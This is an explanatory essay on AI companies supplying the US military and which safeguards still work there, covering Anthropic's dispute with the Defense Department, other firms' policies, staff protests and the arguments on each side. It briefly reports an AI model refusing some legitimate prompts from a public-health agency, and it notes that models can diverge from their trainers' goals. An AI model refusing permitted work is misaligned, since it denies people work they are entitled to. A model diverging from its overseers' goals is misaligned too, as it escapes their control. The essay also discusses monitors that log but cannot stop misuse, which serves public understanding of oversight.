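# Should AI companies work with the military, and is that the right question for military AI safety?

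## What do armed forces buy from AI companies, and what counts as a safeguard?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models now sell them to armed forces. The companies, their employees and the public openly disagree about whether they should. A separate question is which protections against harmful use and harmful error still work once the military is running the model. Answering one question does little to answer the other, because a company can sell the same model with many protections or hardly any, and a company that refuses to sell has no say over what a competitor supplies instead.

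Much of the public record on both questions is American. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has published its AI strategy, and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, has sued it.

### What the models do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Developers train it on very large datasets without designing it for a specific use, so a military can buy access first and find uses afterwards. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported defence uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In intelligence work, the model reads and sorts more material than analysts could get through. In planning, it drafts and compares courses of action, and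 in cyber operations, it helps find software weaknesses to repair or exploit.

Proposing targets is the use of AI closest to the fighting. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was doing this for the American campaign in Iran, inside the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from the contractor Palantir.

Armed forces also buy AI for office work. The DoD's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, excludes support functions such as logistics and personnel management from its definition of a military AI capability, because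 operational uses raise concerns under international law that most support functions do not. A headline that a military "uses ChatGPT" could refer to either operational use or support work.

The DoD wants more of the operational kind. In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026). An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without direction at each one. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

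### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A model that proposes targets to an officer is decision support, because a person then decides what to do with the information. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making that choice in each case. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition in the DoD's policy, Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. In disputes between companies and the DoD, the usual phrase is "fully autonomous weapon", meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely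 conflate the various terms.

American policy does not forbid such weapons. According to the Department of Defense's published summary, their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officials often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no such requirement exists.

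Some systems are borderline cases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms, in which one team would use OpenAI's models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions. A model used this way would not choose targets, but it could still send the swarm to the wrong place by mistranslating a command.

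### Three routes into the military

The simplest route is a direct contract between the developer and the DoD. On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the DoD's adoption of AI, announced the best-known examples in *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an award with a ceiling of $200 million to develop agentic workflows across a range of missions. The ceiling is the most the DoD may spend under each agreement, not the amount it has spent. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build working prototypes, which it would fine-tune (train further) on DoD data.

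The military gets other models through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the military. Palantir did this with Claude on classified networks. The developer then deals with the integrator. Tillipman notes that the terms governing use in the field may be in a commercial agreement between the two, with different rights and remedies from any agreement the developer has signed with the DoD. An integrator can also change models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models months before.

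The remaining route is a shared platform, where the DoD runs one website that offers several suppliers' models. The main example is GenAI.mil. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced it in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed at the end of August 2026, more than six months after OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would be added. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to DoD figures reported by Fortune (2026). The platform is still fairly closed. One official told Vincent that other software could not call its models and that the official could not build agents there.

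One company can be on all three routes at once. OpenAI has a July 2025 award, a place on GenAI.mil and, by Michael's account, users on Maven. Security levels and deployment methods differ by route, so any statement about how OpenAI's protections work in military use needs to specify the deployment.

### The terms of sale

All four July 2025 awards were other transaction agreements, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), by the legal scholar who wrote *Military AI Policy by Contract*. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the standard rulebook for US government purchases. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other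 Transaction Authority* explains that officials may change or leave out clauses that an ordinary contract must contain, such as those on termination, audits and intellectual property.

This type of agreement appeals to companies that have never done defence work and do not want the accounting systems that come with it. DoD spending commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. GAO warns of reduced accountability and transparency. These agreements have no default safeguards, only the protections the parties negotiate. In an ordinary commercial purchase, the starting point is the supplier's standard terms, including its rules on use.

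The DoD's standard demand in these negotiations is an "any lawful use" clause (sometimes worded "all lawful purposes"), which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put such language into any DoD contract for AI services. The Constitution, statutes and the law of war still bind the DoD, but the clause removes any further limits the supplier would have set. Anthropic's refusal to give up two such limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, led to the lawsuit.

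The clause also affects who interprets the law. Tillipman argues that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of what is lawful at the moment of use, and that a supplier that disagrees can usually only start a dispute afterwards. According to the abstract of *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the memorandum, the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

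It is less clear how far the demand extends into the technology. Hegseth also wrote that the DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reasonably reads this as covering technical controls as well as written rules, but the wording mentions only usage policy.

### Misuse and error

Misuse occurs when a person asks for something wrong and the model, working as designed, provides it. For example, an intelligence officer without the legal authority to do so might have a model compile profiles of Americans who attended a protest. A model makes an error when it does something nobody asked for, such as including a hospital when a planner asks for a list of ammunition depots near a front line.

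Errors of this sort come with the technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit there, treats as undisputed that such models can diverge from their trainers' goals or reproduce mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk rises when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. Enemy tampering fits neither word neatly, but it seems best to treat it as another cause of error, since the operator still gets a result that nobody on their side requested. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, listed enemy cyber attacks alongside human error and coding faults as causes of weapon failure.

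Error and misuse call for different protections. A supplier and a military both have reason to reduce error, since no commander wants a hospital on a target list, even if they disagree about how reliable a model has to be. Misuse is harder to address because they may not agree on what counts as misuse. If a supplier's rules prohibit a lawful operation, the supplier considers it misuse, but an "any lawful use" clause permits it. A single application can also raise both concerns. Anthropic objected to domestic surveillance partly because existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

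### The safeguards

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of harmful use or harmful error, whether technical, contractual, legal or organisational. A guardrail is a technical safeguard in or around the model.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Supplier, before delivery | Misuse and error |
| Filters and classifiers | Supplier, or whoever hosts the model | Misuse |
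| Monitoring | Supplier, host or customer | Misuse, and errors that recur |
| Usage policy | Supplier writes it, customer follows it | Misuse, and error in tasks the model is not ready for |
| Contract terms | Both parties, then whoever settles disputes | Mainly misuse |
| Place of deployment | Both parties choose it, the host runs it | Misuse and error, through the controls it allows |
| Testing | Customer | Error |
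| Legal review | Customer's lawyers | Unlawful use, and weapons that cannot be used lawfully |
| Human control | Commanders and operators | Error, and misuse by others |

The first safeguard is training, which changes the model itself. Developers train the model until it tends to follow instructions reliably and to refuse, or decline to carry out, certain requests. Filters and classifiers are separate programs around the model. A filter blocks set patterns, and a classifier scores a prompt or an answer for signs of prohibited use. The system can then stop the exchange as it happens.

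Guardrails can also interfere with legitimate work, which is part of the DoD's complaint. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency considered the limits malicious or negligent.

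Monitoring means recording what users ask and what the model does so that someone can look for patterns. A monitor may not be able to stop anything. For example, the monitor on Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

A usage policy is the supplier's written rules on what customers may do with the model. The policy for DoD work on Claude was looser than the public one because it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Usage policies address error as well as misuse, because some prohibitions cover tasks the supplier thinks the model is not ready for. Contract terms make the rules legally binding between the parties. They can also give the supplier rights to obtain information, suspend service or terminate the contract,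 and a breach gives the supplier a legal claim even where the underlying law gives it none.

Where a model is deployed determines which of the supplier's controls can run. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre operated by the supplier or a cloud provider, and users send requests to it. In an edge deployment, the model runs on a device in the field. OpenAI says that its classified agreement is cloud-only and that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", its term for the classifiers, monitoring and other controls it runs around a deployed model. Washington Technology reports that OpenAI presents the absence of edge devices as a barrier to use in autonomous weapons.

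The customer is responsible for the last three safeguards. Testing shows how often a system fails and under what conditions, and Goussac and Boulanin argue that buyers need to be able to check suppliers' claims independently. In legal review, military lawyers examine whether a weapon or a planned operation complies with the law. Human control means a person with authority can judge, change or stop what the system is about to do.

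The Department of Defense has written versions of all three for weapons. It requires a weapon system to have performed reliably "under realistic conditions", and requires the people who authorise or operate it to comply with the law of war. But the scope clause of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* refers to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. A language model that only gives an officer a list of proposed targets is not obviously covered.

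## How have AI companies, their staff and the public answered the question so far?

Google, OpenAI and Meta once published rules against some or all military use of their AI. Each dropped or loosened them between January 2024 and February 2025 and has since made its models available to the US military, as has xAI. Anthropic also supplied the military until the DoD cancelled its contracts in a dispute over two limits. Employees have objected throughout, and they got far more of what they wanted in 2018 than in 2026.

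### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began as a US Department of Defense pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone video. In April 2018 The New York Times reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter opposing the company's involvement in the project. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to leave Maven and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). By May about a dozen employees were resigning, for reasons that ranged from ethics to the company's lack of openness, according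 to a Gizmodo article cited by Fortune (2018). Google defended the contract as only a test.

Google then gave way and confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Within days it published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. In *AI at Google: our principles*, the company promised not to build weapons, or other technology with the "principal purpose" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

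The employees had asked for more than this. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It was also arguable whether the phrase "principal purpose" ruled out Maven itself, since software that labels objects in video has many uses besides air strikes.

The protest led Google to leave Maven, but the military still got the capability. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Maven is also where Claude reportedly proposed targets for the campaign in Iran.

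### The end of three bans

OpenAI's written policy was stricter than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, it prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the company had removed the military wording without announcing it. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, and kept a ban on developing or using weapons.

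OpenAI's spokesperson first said the rewrite was an attempt to create principles that people could easily remember and apply. In a later email he added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the DoD's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that banning only weapons would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the product was not narrowly a weapon. Her prediction has proved largely accurate. In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to national security on the day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject, and by July 2025 it had its DoD award.

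Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download for free, prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live reported. In November 2024, the company kept the ban but made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors, according to Deccan Herald, and it also offered the models to agencies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He wrote that Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents and that Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

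Meta's ban may never have prevented much. Once a customer downloads a model, the supplier has no obvious way to filter or monitor how they use it. IBM was already installing Llama in data centres that national security agencies run themselves. Clegg said the countries that deploy the models are responsible for using them ethically and lawfully.

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the 2018 principles with three broad tenets on innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The company kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should work together to create AI that "supports national security". It did not mention that it had removed the list of applications it would not pursue.

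### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic entered the defence market at about the same time as Meta opened Llama to military use. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes this as a change of stance for both companies and reports that Anthropic offered Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through contractors. Claude later became the first model the DoD brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. A senior official told Axios in early 2026 that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

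Anthropic is a willing defence supplier, though many people think it refuses military work. It accepted a DoD award, built Claude Gov and loosened its usage policy for defence work. The only uses it refused were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth directed the DoD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying from a supplier endangers national security. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has gone to court to overturn the designation. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

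xAI took the opposite course. It agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. She mentions no limits of xAI's own. By her account Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

| Position | Company | Basis |
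|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None of the five | OpenAI until January 2024 and Meta until November 2024, on paper |
| Supply with fixed limits | Anthropic | Would sell again, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons |
| Any lawful use, with the company's own limits stated alongside | OpenAI, Google | Agreements of February and April 2026 |
| Any lawful use | xAI | Nolan's report of its agreement |
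| Supply by exception to a ban | Meta | Its announcement of November 2024 |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. It reached its classified agreement on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits. But the contract also lets the DoD use the models for "all lawful purposes", so OpenAI belongs in the same group as Anthropic only if the red lines restrict the government more than the law already does.

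OpenAI restated its position in July 2026 in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which seem less restrictive than its February red line. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that the principles cover its existing work for the DoD. In the principles, OpenAI declines to support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but says people need not decide on every action a system takes, provided they make informed decisions about such things as the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that attacks on its own within those limits is still a fully autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Read plainly, the February red line ruled out using OpenAI's models to direct such a weapon, whereas the July principles might allow it. OpenAI maintains that the two are consistent. It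 also states that it does not categorically exclude targeting or offensive military operations.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, still prohibits ordinary customers from using the company's services to develop, buy or use weapons, and requires them to get its approval for any national security purpose. OpenAI may grant exceptions to named partners case by case. Before 2024, anyone could tell from the published rule that military use was banned, but whether a given project is allowed now depends on a review inside the company.

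Google also makes decisions of this kind, and one of them became public. It withdrew from the DoD's $100 million drone-swarm challenge in February 2026, telling the government on the 11th that it lacked the resources to continue. Tom's Hardware reports that internal records seen by Bloomberg show the withdrawal followed an ethics review. The sequence suggests that ethical concerns influenced the decision, but doesn't prove that they were the deciding factor.

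In late April Google amended an existing contract to let the DoD use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that it places no enforceable obligation on the DoD.

Google's 2025 post helps reconcile the two decisions. In it, Google said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on general-purpose technology. The drone challenge meant building something for a military purpose, while the April agreement gave the customer access to an existing model. That distinction may matter to Google's engineers, who would not have to build the drone software themselves. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about the result, because another contractor could use a general-purpose model to do the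 same job. One team in the drone challenge planned to do this with OpenAI's models.

### The protests of 2026

When news of the likely classified deal leaked, Google employees again wrote to Pichai. Nolan reported close to 600 signatures at that stage, and Tom's Hardware reported more than 600 when the employees delivered the letter. A week later, an unnamed researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told Nolan that the count had reached about a thousand. That is a quarter of the 2018 figure. Some staff also objected under their own names. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful". Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so.

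Some OpenAI staff objected to the company's agreement, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, two days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI published additional contract language on the surveillance of Americans.

On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to its designation. This was unusual because their employers stood to gain business from Anthropic's exclusion. A source told Axios that some Anthropic engineers were uncomfortable with DoD work while the company was still defending its place on the classified networks.

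### Why staff have less influence than in 2018

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the job market first. She told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting have made technology workers easier to replace, and that companies now hope AI may replace some engineers. A threat to resign carries less weight when the employer is already trying to cut staff. Nolan also said that technology workers had never organised much because employers had treated them well.

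She also thinks Google learned from the protest. It shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder for employees to find one another. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the classified deal because Google never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. The newer petition's lower number of signatures could mean that fewer employees object to military work than in 2018, or that fewer heard about the petition or felt safe signing it.

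The business has changed as well. In 2018 Google could drop a single test contract for a specific task, but in 2026 it was selling access to its main general-purpose model, and its competitors had already accepted the same terms. It could also cite Anthropic as a warning of what might happen to a supplier that refused them.

These explanations come largely from people who opposed the deals, and they may understate what protest still achieves. OpenAI added extra language on surveillance in March, within days of the backlash, and held listening sessions with employees while it drafted its July principles. Neither episode shows that employees caused the change, and OpenAI said it added the March language to make its principles as clear as possible. Still, employees appear to have had more success changing the terms of a sale than stopping one. Google's withdrawal from the drone challenge is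 the exception, and it happened out of public view.

### Executives, customers and outside groups

Petitions record the views of people who feel strongly enough to sign, and executives may see the matter differently. For his thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies of various sizes and interviewed some of them. He found that the industry saw the DoD as an attractive customer, and that contract law and procurement practice were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Bowne was serving in the US military at the time and wrote the thesis to help the DoD attract such companies. His findings predate the current agreements and cover the people who sign contracts, so they are little evidence of what the engineers and researchers who protest against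 those contracts think. The findings do help explain why companies moved towards defence work so readily once they had relaxed their rules.

Nolan reports that some customers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement. A boycott shows that some people care enough to change their behaviour, but not what share of the public agrees with them.

Anthropic's supporters in court include former service secretaries and retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations. Their support for Anthropic does not mean they all support limits on military AI. A trade association, for example, can object to the government punishing a supplier over a contract dispute and still be content for its members to sell on any lawful terms.

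## Which arguments for and against supplying the military hold up?

People who favour supplying the military argue mainly that democracies need capable models because their adversaries will have them, that elected governments should make military decisions, and that a careful supplier does more good by taking part than by refusing. People who favour refusal or limits argue that a supplier shares responsibility for harm it could foresee, that models are too unreliable for some tasks, that AI makes lawful surveillance far more intrusive, and that military AI could speed up an arms race or concentrate power. Several of these arguments are sound but support narrower conclusions than their advocates draw. Most also depend on whether a company's refusal would keep the technology from the military.

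### Adversaries will have AI too

One argument for supplying the military has three premises: rivals will put capable models to military use, those models will give them a real advantage, and only a few companies build the best ones. If they hold, a military that cannot buy from those companies will fall behind. Anthropic and OpenAI both make this argument. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. OpenAI gave the growing use of AI by potential adversaries as its first reason for signing a classified agreement.

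Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) develop the argument in more detail in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and their main concern is that AI can bring scientific advances forward by decades, while new American missiles and submarines are meant to serve until late this century. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the hardest protein structures would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. If something similar happened in code-breaking or submarine detection, a country that had not run powerful models on those problems could not know what an adversary might have found. They also point to China, where AI companies already work closely with the armed forces.

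In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, so the advantage they describe is a forecast. They also found that the US had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They mostly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, and did not list suppliers' usage policies among the main causes.

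The argument is about whether to supply the military, but the disputes of 2026 were about the terms of supply. Amodei accepts all three premises but refuses two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. He says that, as far as he knew, these limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. To argue against them on these grounds, someone would have to show that the excluded uses affect the balance with an adversary. That is plausible for autonomous weapons, which Amodei says may prove critical to national defence. It is much harder to see how mass surveillance of Americans would help deter China.

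Some critics object to the customer instead. In *a cookie for dario* (2026), the technology writer Anil Dash refers to military action against targets in international waters that he considers illegal under American and international law. He finds it inexcusable for any technology platform to help officials commit such crimes. If he is right about the law, the need to keep up with adversaries does not excuse helping with those operations, though it could still justify helping with others.

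### Elected governments should make military decisions

Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Luckey argues that limits that sound simple require hard judgements. If a supplier allows autonomous systems only for defence, someone has to decide whether defence includes protecting a ship during an attack, or stationing a carrier group off a hostile coast. If the supplier has a say in that decision, a company that voters cannot remove is helping to make military policy.

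Others add precedents. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) observes that private companies supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without getting a veto over how they were used. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, says nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then tell it which missions to fly.

But a company that declines to sell to the military is not giving it orders. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, argues that people in a democracy must be free to turn down government work they oppose without facing crushing retaliation. Rozenshtein, a law professor, accepts both this and the F-35 point. He thinks they are compatible in principle, since the company can keep its limits and the DoD can find another supplier. Wiblin agrees that Luckey's practical worry could be a reasonable ground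 for ending the contract. The democratic argument therefore supports the government's right to end a contract, but not a duty for companies to sell on the government's terms.

The word "veto" fits a supplier that must approve individual uses during an operation much better than one whose limits both sides agreed to before the sale, because commanders can plan around limits they already know. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the DoD would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought restrictions on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei says the company never objected to a particular operation.

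Luckey's F-35 objection also applies with more force to Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance than to its limit on fully autonomous weapons. Aircraft manufacturers do tell air forces how fast and how heavily loaded an aircraft can safely fly, and Amodei presents the limit on autonomous weapons partly as a restriction of that sort, based on what the product can do. The limit on mass surveillance is mainly a judgement about what the government ought to do with a product that works.

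It also matters which elected leaders made the decision. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, points out in reply to Thompson that Congress was absent from the dispute. Rozenshtein says that Congress has imposed some reporting requirements but no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. The DoD's claim to democratic authority would be stronger if it were carrying out a decision by Congress. According to The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon*, officials had also spent years telling AI companies to take responsibility for preventing misuse before the DoD demanded that one company give up its authority to restrict use.

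Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies limit what the military does with their products as supported leaving the military free to choose. This makes it harder to call such restrictions undemocratic, but it doesn't answer Luckey's concern about who has the authority to decide. The question was also too general to show which restrictions people had in mind.

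### A careful supplier does more good inside

OpenAI's case for its agreement relies heavily on this argument. The company says it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards, that it keeps control of its safety stack, and that its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will be involved in the work. By this reasoning, the DoD would have used a model with fewer protections if OpenAI had stayed out.

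Some philosophers accept that contributing to another person's wrongdoing can be justified. The 2013 book review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* quotes the book's conclusion that it "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". The reviewer's example is Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews from the Holocaust.

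Schindler's defence is convincing because the good he did is easy to identify. A supplier needs to show something comparable, such as a control that stops prohibited requests or a right to information that it exercises. Anthropic had little of this, because its limits for the DoD existed only in a contract. It could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude. Its presence may still have influenced people in ways the record does not show, but it had few means of finding out. OpenAI claims much more control, so its argument depends on whether its controls work.

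A company can also reuse this argument each time it drops a safeguard to stay on as a supplier, because it can always say that somebody worse would take over the work if it left. According to the review, Lepora and Goodin want people to recognise that their actions need justifying before they are committed to a damaging course. A supplier could do that by deciding in advance which changes would make it leave. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, although it does not expect this.

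### A supplier shares responsibility for foreseeable harm

People arguing about military work often use the word "complicity", usually without defining it. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines it as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are instead co-principals, and each bears full responsibility. Complicity comes in degrees, depending on factors such as how close the contribution was to the wrong, how often the accomplice made it and whether it could be reversed.

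These distinctions fit the different ways of selling AI quite well. A developer that adapts a model to a military task is closer to any particular strike than one whose general-purpose model reaches the military through an integrator. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, counts consultants as co-principals when they customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people.

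Working alongside the customer may let OpenAI's engineers notice misuse, but it also brings the company closer to anything the customer does wrong. A supplier that never checks how its product is used is more distant but less able to prevent harm. It would be odd to conclude that not checking is the better choice, so distance cannot be the only thing that counts.

Not knowing how a product is used is a weak excuse for supplying it. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's example of an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit even if he is sceptical of the company's aims. An AI supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause may never learn what its model did in a given operation, but it can foresee the kinds of use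 that the clause allows.

The best reply to the complicity argument is that complicity requires a wrong. A company that helps an army fight a just war by lawful means is not complicit in anything. The argument supports refusing all military work only if military force is always wrong, or if this particular customer is likely to do serious wrong with the product. Otherwise, it supports restrictions on particular uses. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, takes a similar view and praises Anthropic for trying to define what it will and will not do before the technology outpaces the moral debate.

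### Models are not reliable enough for some tasks

In February 2026, Amodei wrote that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This argument depends on the consequences of a mistake, since an officer can check a bad summary against its source but nobody can undo a strike. In a January email to the DoD, Amodei also said that his company's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it did not mean to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

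This argument has good replies. The military also tests the model, and it knows the mission better than the supplier does. Human soldiers make lethal mistakes too, so it is fair to compare the weapon with the people it would replace. Rozenshtein says autonomous weapons might reduce both civilian and military casualties in some situations. If they did, a supplier's refusal would lead to more deaths.

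Amodei leaves open the possibility that the weapons could become acceptable. He offered to work with the DoD on making the systems more reliable and said the department had not accepted. A limit based on reliability should end once the model is reliable enough, and the parties could agree beforehand on what evidence would show that it is. Higher accuracy alone would not answer his separate objection that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops do.

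DoD spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. If that was the DoD's settled intention, the limit would have barely restricted it at the time. The practical disagreement was about future use and whether the company or the department would judge when the technology was ready. The reliability argument is a good reason to withhold a model from specific tasks until the evidence improves, but not from work where people can catch its errors.

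### AI makes lawful surveillance more intrusive

American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei gives this as his main example of the law falling behind. Each record may reveal little, such as that a phone was near a clinic or that someone searched for a lawyer. Someone who combines thousands of these records can work out a person's health, beliefs, friendships and habits, and AI can do this automatically for a whole population.

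Before AI, the work needed to profile people from purchased records protected them in a way that no statute did. Suppose an analyst needs one day to build a profile. Then 1,000 analysts working 250 days a year can build 250,000 profiles, which would cover less than a tenth of one per cent of Americans. The agency has to choose whom to investigate, and it will probably choose people it has some reason to suspect. If software can build a profile for a few cents, the agency can profile everyone and look for suspects afterwards, without any change in the law on buying the records.

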